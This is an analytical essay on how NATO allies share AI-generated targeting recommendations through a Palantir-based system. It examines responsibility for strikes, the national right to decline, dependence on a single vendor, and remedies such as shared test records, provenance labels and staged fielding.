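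Allies also keep secrets from one another. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Guide to the Mission Partner Environment* describes a shift from "need to know" towards "need to share", but each partner's disclosure rules still apply. Maven can restrict data by a user's role or clearance. Two officers may therefore see the same launcher marked on a map when only one of them can open the photograph that supports the marking.

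An older NATO system has a similar weakness. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a paper from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, explains that the Link 16 data network carries confirmed radar tracks but not the raw echoes, so allies can't combine faint echoes that might together reveal an aircraft. Likewise, an ally who receives only the word "launcher" and a score can't re-examine the picture.

The same score may mean different things with different allies' detectors. Suppose marks scored at 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time with one ally's detector and 60 per cent of the time with another's. A headquarters that doesn't know which model produced which mark will rank them equally. If two allies run the same model, both may report the same mistake, which can look like confirmation from two countries. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes the opposite problem, in which different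 parts of a force generate competing recommendations and authority becomes fragmented.

*Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more hopeful. It finds advantages in all four uses of decision support among allies that it examines: a common map, targeting, decisions on what to disclose to partners, and translation. It concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Staffs have tracked national caveats, the restrictions that each country places on its forces or data, in "enormous spreadsheets". Software could apply those caveats faster and miss fewer of them.

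The conclusion is plausible for adoption. Full security accreditation of MSS NATO took a year, while accreditation on American networks can take 18 months. But the conclusion has little bearing on reliability, and some of the obstacles are limits on the use of force. For example, a government that imposes a caveat keeping its aircraft away from certain targets slows the coalition deliberately.

### From one ally's model to another ally's aircraft

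Suppose an aid agency rents a warehouse, and ally A's model flags it as a probable ammunition depot because the truck traffic resembles that at earlier depots. A's analyst nominates it as a target, a NATO headquarters checks the nomination in the shared system, and ally B receives the order to bomb it.

| Step | Responsibility | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A nominates the warehouse | A, for its image, its model and its analyst's judgement | A can withhold the image or forbid its use for targeting |
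| NATO staff check it | The commander, for accepting the target and ordering the strike | The commander can reject it or demand a second source; staff and legal advisers can object |
| NATO assigns it to B | B, for agreeing to take part | B's national representative can decline |
| B's aircrew attack | B, for its forces' conduct; the crew and their commander, for their own decisions | The crew must break off if they see that the target is civilian |

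Coalition air commands have long given each country's representative this power to decline, which officers call the red card. B cannot pass its responsibility to A's software. Gregory Allen, then of CSIS, told the Paris conference that states are responsible for the actions of their forces and that AI does not change that. A might share the responsibility under international law if it had known the building was civilian, but a good-faith mistake based on its model's output would rarely meet that test. Lawyers disagree about when NATO is responsible for a mistake by multinational staff and when its members are. The country that drops the bomb therefore carries much of the legal burden, although it may know the least about the nomination.

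The value of the right to refuse depends on what each ally can see. Suppose 50 of A's 1,000 nominations are wrong. With access to the images, NATO staff catch 80 per cent of the errors and B catches half of the rest, so five wrong targets remain. If A's images are too secret to share, and the staff and B each catch only 20 per cent, the number is

50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32.

Every officer in the table was present in both cases, and a log would show the same approvals.

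B's review also adds time. If its lawyer needs 20 minutes and the coalition wants the whole chain to take 25, B will come under pressure to hurry or to approve whole classes of target in advance. ACT's descriptions of its goal do not mention national reviews. After a wrong strike, B's investigators would need A's records of the model and the image, which A might again keep secret. The two countries should therefore agree on access beforehand.

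### One American supplier

Forsal.pl reports that France and Germany have long been sceptical of relying on Palantir, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted its products. NATO's announcement of the June milestone did not name the company, an omission the *Times* considered deliberate. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British arm, told the paper that a visitor to SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on every screen, and that NATO would use it to choose targets in a war with Russia. Mosley has a commercial interest in saying this, but if he is right, an outage would force staff back to methods they practise less and less.

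Col. Arnel David of Task Force Maven responded to such worries in SIGNAL Media by saying that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. It owns the data, runs the software on its own servers and controls the updates. These arrangements make it harder for an outsider to read the data or push through an unwanted change. But they don't establish who could repair or adapt the software if Palantir, or the US government, stopped cooperating.

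ECFR cites a case in which European allies needed Washington's approval for the use of their own missiles. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules, so Ukraine at first could not use the missiles against targets inside Russia. ECFR does not show that the same rules would give Washington a veto over MSS NATO.

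In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the NATO allies say they are developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". "Interoperable" describes only the cloud, though ECFR reads the declaration as a pledge to make a range of new capabilities interoperable, including AI models. The quoted sentence sets no common test for the models, so a shared cloud could carry one ally's untested output to all the others.

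ECFR wants the source code open to every participating government and certified by an independent multinational body, roughly as the Linux Foundation maintains the core of Linux. If the United States refuses, ECFR says, Europeans and their closest partners should build their own system despite the high cost. Open code would help inspectors find a hidden control, but testers would still have to find out whether a detector fails in snow. A second system, such as France's Arcadia, would make it less likely that every headquarters repeats the same error, but it would need its own tests and could recreate the old problems of exchanging data. The Atlantic Council suggests a cheaper precaution, which is to rehearse using secondary systems for passing information.

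The Pentagon has had a similar problem with language models. CSIS reports that after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models. CSET says the US government's actions against Anthropic have made allies more doubtful about US suppliers and more interested in "sovereign AI".

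### Four remedies

**Shared test records** would let B learn that A's detector had never processed winter images before B accepted a winter target. They would also save small countries from repeating every trial. But a list of a detector's blind spots would be useful to an enemy, and suppliers may also object. A could share a summary listing the model, the conditions tested and the number of trials, and keep the images and detailed failures secret. B would still have to trust A's testers.

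**Labels that travel with AI output** would show which model produced a nomination, which sources it used, when the sensor took the image and whether a person had checked the nomination. NATO's "not for targeting" tag for images already works this way. Labels would also show when two reports come from the same source. They can't correct a false nomination, and a summary of several reports may omit them.

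**National opt-outs** deal best with differences of law, since no ally has to accept another's view of whether an oil depot is a lawful target. They may slow strikes less than critics fear. If three allies could each carry out a strike and each independently declined one target in ten, all three would decline only one in a thousand, though the real figure would be higher because they would often object to the same targets. But this also means that a headquarters can keep passing a doubtful target along until it reaches the ally with the loosest rules, so an opt-out protects the country that refuses but not the people at the target.

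**Staged fielding** would release tools in order of the harm an uncaught error could do. APLN's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* recommends something similar for Australia, where higher-risk AI would wait until a shared data system met set standards for data and interoperability. Good data is not proof of an accurate model, so NATO would need performance tests as well. It might use stages like these:

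| Likely harm | Examples | Required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Searching files, translating routine messages | A basic test and regular spot checks |
| Wasted effort that staff can correct | Supply forecasts, sorting images for analysts | A test in the season and region of use, and a working fallback |
| Deaths | Nominating targets, planning attacks | An independent test, a staff trial with planted errors, and a second source for each target |

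Staged deployment answers much of the case for early deployment, because staffs would start learning at once on tasks where mistakes do little harm. Critics can reply that a tool's stage has to depend on the situation as well as the task, since a mistranslated message that is a nuisance in peacetime could start a battle in a crisis. Good results in logistics are also weak evidence that a tool will work well in targeting, and commanders in a war will want to skip stages.

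NATO's public plan instead rolls the system out by organisational unit. Forces News reports that it is available to everyone in Allied Command Operations and that NATO expects to extend it to the whole enterprise. David describes resistance from a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Some may dislike change, but others may have doubts that a staged trial could confirm or remove.

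NATO cannot force a member to test its model, but it can decide what enters its own system. It could program MSS NATO to admit a nomination to the targeting workflow only if it has a label and a test record. An ally that disagreed could still strike the target under national command. The United States flew its stealth bombers under national command over Yugoslavia in 1999, and one of them hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.
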